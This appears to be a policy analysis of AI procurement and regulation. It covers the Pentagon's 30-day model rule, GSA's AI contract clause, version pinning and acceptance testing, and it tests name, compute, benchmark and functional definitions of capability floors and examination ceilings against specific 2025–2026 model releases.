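A newer model can also be worse at a particular job. Suppose a supply unit uses a model to turn field reports into orders for spare parts, and has found errors in 2% of the orders. The supplier's next model writes better software but misreads the unit's abbreviations and gets 5% of orders wrong. Hegseth's 30-day paragraph doesn't require the new model to do at least as well as the old one, or require the unit to test the new model on its reports before switching. Elsewhere in the memo, he lists test, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they inhibit rapid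 experimentation and fielding. He also creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Under a narrow reading of "enables", the department must be able to deploy a new model within 30 days but doesn't have to do so, and the supply unit could keep its old one. That would be a sensible rule, but Hegseth also writes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". An officer who keeps a year-old model because it passed a test would have trouble reconciling that decision with this statement.

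The memo's second primary criterion, "model objectivity", doesn't set a capability floor either. Hegseth gave the AI office 90 days to establish benchmarks for it, but by objectivity he mainly means freedom from ideological tuning. A model could meet both criteria and still fail at a task such as ordering the right spare parts.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the department has kept to the 30 days. The memo calls for measuring deployment speed on seven projects, including GenAI.mil, which is meant to bring leading models to three million staff, but the results go to senior officials in monthly reports. The dispute with Anthropic shows that the department can put other aims ahead of having the newest models. The same memo demanded models free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications. Anthropic refused, and the designation that followed lets the department exclude even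 the newest Claude models.

The rule would work better if it separated delivery from use. Suppliers would have 30 days to make a new model available inside the department's systems, and each unit would then decide whether to switch after testing the model on its own work. The memo also requires program managers to buy systems with modular interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. This would help units switch models, and they could go back to the old model if the new one performed poorly.

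### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies, including the Pentagon, can order from. Its AI clause, 552.239-7001, addresses what happens when a supplier changes the model during a contract.

GSA issued the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and a revised draft on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). It then issued the final version as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause has applied since 19 October, and Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that it includes changes industry groups had asked for. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, officials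 may also add it to existing contracts.

The table compares the final terms with the first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The details on successor access and testing tools come from Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), and the details on scope come from the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

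| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Access to the successor before the old model goes | 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one, with "reasonable efforts" | The same, but weaker if another company withdraws the model |
| Notice of a harmful change | Within seven days of identifying it | The same |
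| Government testing | With its own benchmarks; the contractor must provide tools | With its own benchmarks; the contractor must make best efforts to provide tools |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs | At most 25% of the affected order |

The 30 days of overlapping access are the most useful part for a buyer concerned with capability. An agency can send the same work to both models and compare the results while its staff keep using the old one. Zava argues that a retirement notice alone is much less useful, because the buyer still doesn't know whether the replacement works.

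The protection doesn't guarantee access, because it requires only "reasonable efforts." GSA's March draft also didn't define major and minor versions, so a supplier could arguably have halved the testing period by calling a large change version 5.2 instead of version 6.

The seven-day notice requirement covers changes that make answers less accurate or weaken safeguards, even if the model keeps its name. But the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that never tests its product will have nothing to report. The agency therefore needs to run its own tests.

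The March draft contained no minimum score, and none appears in the published accounts of the final clause. An agency could find that a successor model gets 88% of the agency's cases right, down from 92% for the old model, and could suspend the successor, but the clause wouldn't define whether 88% was good enough. An agency that wants a floor has to put it in its own order.

### What suppliers objected to

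Many government contractors build their products on another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) pointed out that these contractors can't compel the developer to warn them about changes, and often learn of one only if the developer publishes release notes. The June draft still required contractors to give 30 days' written notice before replacing a model.

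GSA partly accepted this. When another company withdraws the model, the contractor must now tell the agency within five business days of finding out and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. That is fair to the contractor, but it leaves the agency with the risk. The Coalition suggested that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading developers and publish a list of those it accepts. This seems better, because GSA has far more bargaining power than a small software company. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* had warned that small businesses might struggle to keep up with the notices when the platforms they use change often.

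The Coalition also called the seven-day notice impracticable for contractors that don't know about a change. This objection is weaker, since the period begins only when the contractor learns of the change.

Software companies were more worried about secret tests. The March draft didn't require the government to disclose its benchmarks, and the June draft required disclosure only if the government took action against a contractor. In its *Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that companies can't build a product to specifications they haven't seen. It wanted GSA to rely on widely accepted public tests, announce evaluations in advance and limit how often it runs them. It added that many contractors lacked the technical ability to let the government run automated tests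 on their systems.

The objection is strong for tests of bias, where a company may not know what an agency will count as a biased answer, but weaker for tests of ability. Suppliers can train for a public benchmark, which may also have little to do with the agency's work. As a reasonable compromise, an agency could publish the kinds of task, the scoring method, the required score and some practice cases, but keep the real cases secret, as in a school examination.

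GSA softened the language on bias. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective, and GSA removed its earlier ban on embedding partisan judgments. But the government can still test for any factor it chooses and suspend the model at any time. *'Hallelujah'*, the headline of an October report by Will (2026), reflects some suppliers' relief, but they still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

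### Pinning a version

Version pinning keeps a buyer on one exact release of a model until the buyer agrees to change. Developers give each release a dated identifier, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929". Software that requests this identifier keeps getting the same model, whereas software that requests "the latest Claude Sonnet" may get a different model next month.

A pin identifies a model by name, but it avoids the main fault of name-based definitions because it only has to record which model passed the hospital's test, not describe what the hospital needs.

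However, a buyer can use a pinned model version only until the provider retires it. Zava reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire this version of Sonnet on 30 November. The date in the version's identifier is 29 September 2025, so a buyer could have used it for about 14 months. At that rate, a hospital with a five-year contract would need about four replacements.

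A hospital that buys through another company has less time. If the contractor heard from Anthropic on 30 September and used all five business days that GSA's clause allows, the hospital would have learned of the retirement on 7 October, with 54 days left. That is enough for a 30-day comparison if the hospital already has its test cases, but it will probably run out of time if it first has to collect them, get doctors to write reference summaries and agree on a scoring method.

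The testing tools may disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and API, which customers use to test models, to shut down on the same day Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5. A buyer should keep its test cases and scoring method in a form that works without any particular supplier.

A pinned model's weights stay fixed, but users can still be affected if the supplier alters the filters, the hidden instructions that precede each question, or the rules that send some questions to another model, as Anthropic did when it brought back Fable 5. The contract should pin the whole configuration, or at least require notice when part of it changes. The hospital could avoid the forced retirement of its model by running one with published weights on its own computers, but it would then have to maintain and secure the system itself.

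A version pin or notice period doesn't help if a government orders the supplier to switch a model off, as happened to Fable 5 with about 90 minutes' warning. For work that can't stop, the buyer needs a second model, from another supplier, that has already passed the same test.

### Acceptance and no-regression tests

An acceptance test determines whether a product is good enough before the buyer starts to use or pay for it. For the hospital, it could work like this:

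1. Before inviting bids, the hospital collects 500 old records, including long and badly organised ones, and has doctors list what each summary must contain.
2. It publishes the scoring method and a floor of 90% complete summaries, but keeps the records secret.
3. It runs each bidder's product in the configuration its doctors would use. Zava warns that a demonstration on a separate connection to the model may not show how the finished service behaves.
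4. Doctors score the summaries without knowing which product wrote them.

The hospital can reuse the test whenever the supplier offers a new version. It can also add a no-regression term to the fixed floor, requiring the new version to be no worse than the old one.

Suppose the old model passes on 460 of the 500 records and the new one on 465. The average has improved, but the new model passes on 25 records that the old one failed and fails on 20 that the old one handled correctly. A contract that compares only averages would allow those 20 new failures, even if one were a missed penicillin allergy. The hospital could therefore keep a separate list of errors, such as missed allergies, that no replacement may introduce.

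The net gain of five records could also be due to chance. Its standard error is about √(25 + 20) = 6.7 records, so the hospital can be 95% confident only that the new model is no more than six records worse per 500 (5 − 1.645 × 6.7 = −6). The model would fail under a contract that required proof of improvement, but pass under one that allowed a loss of up to two percentage points, or ten records. Such a margin is reasonable, because without one the hospital would reject many replacements that were just as good.

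If the hospital always compares a new model with the previous one, the margin allows performance to decline over time. The hospital could replace a model that passes 92% of records with one that passes 90%, then 88%, and reach 82% after five replacements, even though each new model met the no-regression term. The hospital can prevent this by comparing each new model with the first one it accepted and by keeping the 90% floor.

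The contract doesn't have to make suppliers promise how an unreleased model will perform on secret records, which they will say they can't do. It can let them offer any model while the hospital stays on the old one until a replacement passes. It can also specify what happens if the old model is withdrawn before then. The hospital might be free to leave without a penalty, or the supplier might have to provide another company's model.

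Official contract templates offer limited help with these terms. The EU's model clauses for buying AI, updated in 2025, turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into contract language, including a duty of accuracy. They don't cover acceptance, payment or liability, since they are meant to be attached to a fuller contract. They also leave the buyer to specify the level of accuracy, so an inexperienced hospital could end up with an accuracy requirement that has no useful number in it.

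A buyer can enforce a capability floor only if it is able to switch suppliers. GSA's March draft required suppliers to let agencies export their data, including past conversations and uploaded documents, in open formats such as JSON. In August the Coalition objected to similar terms in the June draft because they might force companies to reveal trade secrets or do custom migration work for free. Ordinary export tools would probably satisfy most buyers, as long as they test the tools before signing.

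Fine-tuning is harder to move to another supplier. Under the March draft, the government owned any custom version made for it, while the supplier kept the underlying model. If the custom version consists of small adjustments to the supplier's model, those adjustments are of little use without it. The hospital should keep its training examples and test records so that it could use them to adapt a rival's model.

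### Paying for results

The hospital could go further and stop specifying a model at all. In outcome-based purchasing, the buyer defines the result it will pay for, such as a summary that a doctor accepts, and the supplier decides how to produce it. The supplier can change models whenever it wants, and the hospital benefits from cheaper or better ones without amending the contract.

Payment terms have to make it worthwhile for the supplier to maintain quality. Suppose a hospital pays $2 for each accepted summary and nothing for a rejected one. The supplier finds a model that costs 10 cents less per summary but raises rejections from 4% to 6%. On 100,000 summaries, the supplier would save $10,000 and lose $4,000 in payments for the 2,000 extra rejections, so it would gain $6,000 by switching to the worse model. If the hospital also deducts $10 for every rejected summary, the extra rejections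 would cost the supplier $24,000, which is more than the $10,000 it would save, so it has a good reason to keep the better model.

But doctors can reject a summary only if they notice the mistake, and one that leaves out an allergy may look fine. The hospital would still have to check a random sample against the full records. Payment by results works best when failures are obvious and easy to correct, as when software sorts incoming letters and a department sends back any it received by mistake. To guard against rare but serious errors, the hospital also needs an acceptance test.

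### Stability and currency

The Pentagon's 30-day rule is meant to keep models from becoming outdated, while pinning a model version avoids the risks of changing it. Each approach suits some uses, so a single update rule for a whole government department will be wrong for many of its users.

| Use | Better default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising patient records | Pin until a successor passes | A new kind of error could injure someone |
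| Deciding benefit claims | Pin, and change on announced dates | Similar claims should get similar treatment |
| Finding flaws in the agency's own software | Newest model within days | Attackers may already have it, and engineers check each result |
| Drafting routine emails | Newest model, with a quick check | Mistakes are easy to see and correct |

The first two uses depend on evidence about a particular model. If the hospital ran a six-month study showing that summaries save time without harming patients, the results apply to the model it studied and are weaker evidence about a replacement, even one that scores better on general benchmarks. An agency that decides benefit claims may also have to explain an old decision in court, which is easier if it knows which version of the model it used.

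But a pinned model also falls behind newer models. If the hospital's model misses an allergy in one summary out of 100 and a new one misses one in 1,000, keeping the old model harms patients too. The hospital will not discover this unless it tests the new one. A contract that pins a model should therefore require the supplier to offer each major successor for testing soon after release, and require the hospital to review its choice at least once a year.

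A Pentagon office that ordered a model through a GSA contract and used GSA's full 30-day testing period, starting on the day of the model's release, would have no time left to fix problems before the Pentagon's deadline. If the deadline applied only to delivery, the office could test the model afterwards while its staff kept using the old one.

Testing every release would also take too much of doctors' time. If a doctor needs six minutes to score a summary, 500 records take 50 hours. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, so a hospital that tested them all would have used 150 hours of doctors' time in about five months. The hospital could instead start with 50 difficult records, which would take five hours, and run the full test only if the new model looked clearly better or the old one was about to be retired. Hospitals with similar records could also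 share the work, with each still checking a small sample of its own.

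## A worked test of the four definitions on the same model releases

The rules examined so far applied to different products and had different aims, so they don't show how the four kinds of definition would treat the same models. Suppose an official drafted two rules on 5 December 2025, each in four versions, and checked them all again a year later. One rule sets a minimum capability level in a tax office's contract for a coding assistant. The other sets a capability ceiling, above which a developer must let a government agency examine a model for 30 days before release.

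### Eight models and their missing numbers

Four of the models below were out when the official drafted the rules, and the other four followed within the year. The compute estimates come from Epoch AI. The index scores come from its data of 1 September 2026, except for Fable 5.2's record score, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November. METR (2026) published the time horizons in January after revising its tests. A dash marks a value that these sources don't give.

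| Model | Released | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Closed | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Closed | – | 150.0 | 5.3 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | Closed, small | – | 146.3 | – |
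| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Open | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.2 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Closed | – | 162.5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Closed | – | 174 | – |

Half of the compute figures and three-quarters of the time horizons are missing, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) helps a little with the missing compute figures by quoting a general statement from Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. A reply to the post points out that Fable and Mythos could still be exceptions, so Fable 5 may be above or below the threshold in American law. Anthropic's statement also casts doubt on EconoTimes' figure of about 10^27 FLOP for the leading models, at least for Anthropic's own.

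Time horizons are missing because METR is a small organisation and each measurement takes a lot of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which staff then check for cheating, and typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR does not promise to cover every model, and the page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time-horizon figure.

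### An answer key

To count a rule's errors, we first have to decide which models it should cover. This test assumes that the tax office's work needs a model with an index score of at least 145, and that a 30-day examination is worthwhile for any model scoring 148 or above. These numbers let us check every version against the same answers, but they aren't based on evidence about tax software or hacking.

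By this key, every model except Grok 3 is good enough for the office, and the agency should examine GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and both Fable models. A rule that used a fixed index score of 145 or 148 would match the key exactly, but only because the key is on the same scale, so none of the draft clauses uses a fixed score.

| Definition | Floor: the office may buy | Ceiling: the agency must examine |
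|---|---|---|
| Name | GPT-5 or its successor | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Compute | Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP |
| Benchmark | Any model within 10 points of the highest index score | Any model with a 50% time horizon above three hours |
| Function | Any product that correctly fixes 70% of bugs like those in the office's records | Any model that, with its safeguards off, can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided |

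### Counting the errors

The next table counts the models that each version wrongly includes, the models it wrongly leaves out, and the models an official couldn't classify from public information. The counts for the ceiling assume that every model is about to be released by its developer. The first three columns of numbers cover the four models available in December 2025, and the last three cover all eight available in December 2026.

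| Rule | 2025: wrongly included | 2025: wrongly left out | 2025: undecidable | 2026: wrongly included | 2026: wrongly left out | 2026: undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor by name | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Floor by compute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Floor by benchmark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Floor by function | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Ceiling by name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
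| Ceiling by compute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ceiling by benchmark | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ceiling by function | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The name-based floor excludes GPT-5's rivals from the first day. It also leaves the status of GPT-5.4 nano undecidable, because that model could be a successor to GPT-5 or only to the earlier GPT-5 nano. The name-based ceiling makes no errors at first, because the official listed exactly the right models, but it misses every dangerous model released afterwards.

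The compute definition does badly in both rules. It lets the office buy Grok 3, the only inadequate model, and excludes two adequate DeepSeek models that were trained with far less compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3% below the floor, while the European Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by 30%. A strict count also treats GPT-5.4 nano as undecidable under the ceiling, although such a small model is very unlikely to have used 10^26 FLOP.

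The benchmark floor has the most surprising result. In December 2025, the highest score was Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1, which put the cut-off at 143.1 and sorted all four models correctly. A year later, Fable 5.2 had raised the cut-off to 164, and the tax office could no longer buy any other model in the table, even though its bugs had not become any harder. The excluded models included Fable 5, which was only five months old. Its exclusion is uncertain because its 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

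The time horizon has different problems when used in the ceiling. METR's original tests put GPT-5 at 2.3 hours, so the rule didn't cover it on the drafting date. The January revision put it at 3.6 hours, which brought it under the rule even though the model hadn't changed. Claude Opus 4.5 had no published time horizon until 19 December, almost four weeks after its release, so the published figure came too late to determine whether a pre-release duty applied.

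By December 2026 the time horizon worked well for the strongest models. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on its ability. An official can still see that Fable 5's time horizon is above three hours, and can safely assume the same of Fable 5.2. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the agency ought to examine, has no time horizon estimate.

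The functional versions produce no wrong classifications because a model can't be classified under them until someone tests it. The exceptions are Fable 5, which can be classified from what Anthropic has said about the hacking ability of Mythos 5, and Fable 5.2, which is stronger than Fable 5.

Public scores can't replace the office's own test. METR found that on tasks taking an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The office needs to know which of these groups its bugs resemble. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from index scores were 33 times the figure based on OpenAI's reports of its internal work and 41 times the figure based on Google's.

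The office also has to choose a sensible functional standard. If it had asked for an assistant "as good as one of our programmers", it might have had to reject every bidder. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

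All these counts depend on the answer key. If 151 were the right score for the ceiling, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would not need examining. The compute version would then have no certain misses, and the name-based list would start with two wrong entries. The undecidable cases would stay the same because they result from missing information, not the key's cutoff.

### How fast each line drifts

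Three calculations help explain the changes over the year. Each takes a recent trend and assumes that it continues.

The first concerns the relative floor. If the highest index score keeps rising by 14 points a year, a floor 10 points below the best model trails it by:

10 ÷ 14 × 12 = 8.6 months

A model that sets a record would therefore stay eligible for about 8.6 months. But the record rose by 20.9 points between December 2025 and November 2026. At that pace, a record-setting model would stay eligible for 5.7 months, and Fable 5 lasted only five. Epoch AI's trend had predicted a best score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1, which put Fable 5.2 at the very top of the range. Had the best score been 168, the cut-off would have been 158 and Fable 5 would still have qualified. A contract with a relative floor exposes the office to such jumps, and the office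 can't control when they happen.

The second concerns a ceiling set well above current models, which might seem to buy the official some time. Suppose the line had been eight times the 5.3 hours of Claude Opus 4.5, or about 43 hours. Reaching it takes three doublings, at the 3.6 months each that Kinniment and colleagues reported:

3 × 3.6 = 10.8 months

This assumes a steady rate and an unchanged set of tasks. At the 196-day doubling time that METR measured since 2019, the same three doublings would take 19 months. METR also warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so no one could have said exactly when a model crossed the line. METR has since added harder tasks, which makes it difficult to compare new results with old ones. Doubling every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.5's figure, time horizons would have reached roughly 53 hours by late November 2026, but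 the longest reported on the new tasks was 27 hours. Either growth was slower than the trend or the new tasks are harder for models than the old ones were.

The starting level is less certain than the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so this error alone could make a forecast of when models will cross a fixed ceiling 4.3 months too early or too late.

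The third calculation concerns compute. If training efficiency triples every year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP needs this much two years later:

10^26 ÷ 3² = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Tripling is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, which works out to a factor of 2.8 a year. The official would have had to lower the ceiling to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year to keep covering the same ability.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost the same index score as GPT-5 and came out eight and a half months later. If compute efficiency tripled every year, it would have needed about 2.2 times less compute, but the estimates in the table differ by a factor of 6.8. This doesn't establish a faster rate, because it is only one pair of models, GPT-5's figure is speculative, and DeepSeek may have trained its model on the outputs of other companies' models. But it suggests that an official who lowered the compute threshold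 exactly on schedule could still miss an efficient model.

### The two rules redrafted

Each version fails differently, so combining them can make up for some of their individual weaknesses. The redrafts use low-effort measures, such as compute and public benchmarks, to decide which models to test, and a functional test to decide everything else.

| Part | Floor: coding assistant | Ceiling: 30-day examination |
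|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fix routine bugs in the tax office's software without causing new ones | Find out before release whether a model could greatly help attackers |
| First screen | An index score of 140 or more, or 14 correct fixes in 20 published practice bugs | More than 10^25 FLOP, or public benchmark results equivalent to an index score of 145, or derived from a model already examined |
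| Test that decides | 200 unpublished bugs from the office's records, with a pass mark of 70% | A two-day trial on secret hacking tasks, with safeguards off |
| Decider | The head of the office's software team | The agency's director, who gives written reasons and whose decision the developer can appeal |
| Review | Yearly, and before any renewal | Every six months, with power to move each number up or down |
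| If the test expires | The accepted version stays while the office collects new bugs | Every screened model gets the full examination, for six months at most |
| Successors | The old version stays until the new one passes | Any version with significant further training repeats the trial |

The screens join their conditions with "or" because a model that fails a screen never reaches the test, so a screen should err towards including too many models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that alternative conditions expand a definition, while conditions that must all be met restrict it. The screens' thresholds are also looser than the answer key's, at 140 against 145 and 145 against 148, to allow for errors in the index.

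The clause on derived models covers distillation and the other shortcuts that the Center for Data Innovation lists, including quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. Small copies made in these ways would have to take the two-day trial even if their own compute and benchmark results fell below the screen.

METR's June evaluation is a partial precedent for the trial. METR wanted a quick answer, so it used a small set of hard tasks, which were enough to show that Mythos 5 was very capable. The tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, so METR relied on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic to conclude that it probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The agency's director would sometimes have to rely on similar evidence, which is why the redraft calls for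 written reasons.

### Running the table again

For the floor, the screen stops Grok 3, which falls 0.9 points short, unless its supplier does well enough on the practice bugs. The other three models of 2025 and all seven of 2026 go on to the test. No adequate model drops out before the office has tried it. Under the name-based floor, two do in 2025 and five in 2026, while under the benchmark floor, none do in 2025 and six do in 2026. The office can also decide every case, because it can run the test itself.

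The test can still give wrong results. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 nano are only about 1.5 points above the key's line for the floor, and with 200 bugs a model near the pass mark could easily pass or fail by luck. Checking the fixes also takes time. If a programmer needs ten minutes for each fix, one model takes 33 hours and seven take 233. But the office would test only the models suppliers offered, and its own automated checks could reject many bad fixes before a programmer looked at them.

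By December 2026, almost any current model would probably pass the floor. That is a problem only if the office expected to use the floor to choose a single model. The office's bugs are no harder than before, so it can accept every model that passes and choose among them on price, in which case a small model like GPT-5.4 nano may well win.

For the ceiling, the screen sends all four 2025 models and all eight 2026 models to the trial, including all five dangerous ones. It would have missed DeepSeek-V4-Pro if it had used only the compute condition, but the model's public benchmark scores qualify it for the trial. Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 nano each go through a two-day trial unnecessarily, but if the trial works as intended, they then avoid the 30 days.

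However, the workload would have been larger than these eight models suggest. Epoch AI's September data include 62 models released between 5 December 2025 and mid-August 2026. Of these, 55 scored at least 145 and would have needed the trial, which is nearly seven a month. According to the answer key, 46 of the 55 would then have needed the full examination. Each examination lasts 30 days, so the agency would have had five or six under way at any time. Some of the 46 are versions of the same model and could share an examination, but a ceiling meant for exceptional models would still have covered about three-quarters of the 62.

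The review clause remedies this, provided the director uses the results. If models scoring between 148 and 155 had repeatedly proved harmless when examined, the director could raise the thresholds for both the trial and the screen. If they had proved dangerous, the agency would need more staff, and raising the thresholds to suit its budget would repeat the mistake of the 2002 supercomputer threshold.

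Even with a well-run agency, the developer has to run the public benchmarks itself before release, because an official index score normally appears only afterwards. A developer that used less than 10^25 FLOP could understate its model's results and avoid the trial. The agency could check those results once Epoch AI published its score, and fine the developer if they were false. That is a reasonable deterrent for a closed model, because the developer can still withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

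Open models also limit how long the ceiling is worth enforcing at a given level. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months before. Bogaart and colleagues described a controlled test in which the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that users had not yet received. When an ability like that is freely available, examining the next closed model for it does much less good, and the agency's time is better spent on whatever only the newest models can do. A six-month review roughly matches the lag between open and closed models.

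The tests need checking too. Mantell and Stewart also reported that Epoch AI had reviewed several AI benchmarks and judged one sound and three flawed, but lacked the information to judge four others. Outsiders could not review a secret trial in this way unless the agency gave them access. A tax office that wrote 200 bad test cases would probably find out when its programmers complained about the assistant it had bought, but an agency whose trial wrongly cleared a model might learn of the mistake only after an attack.
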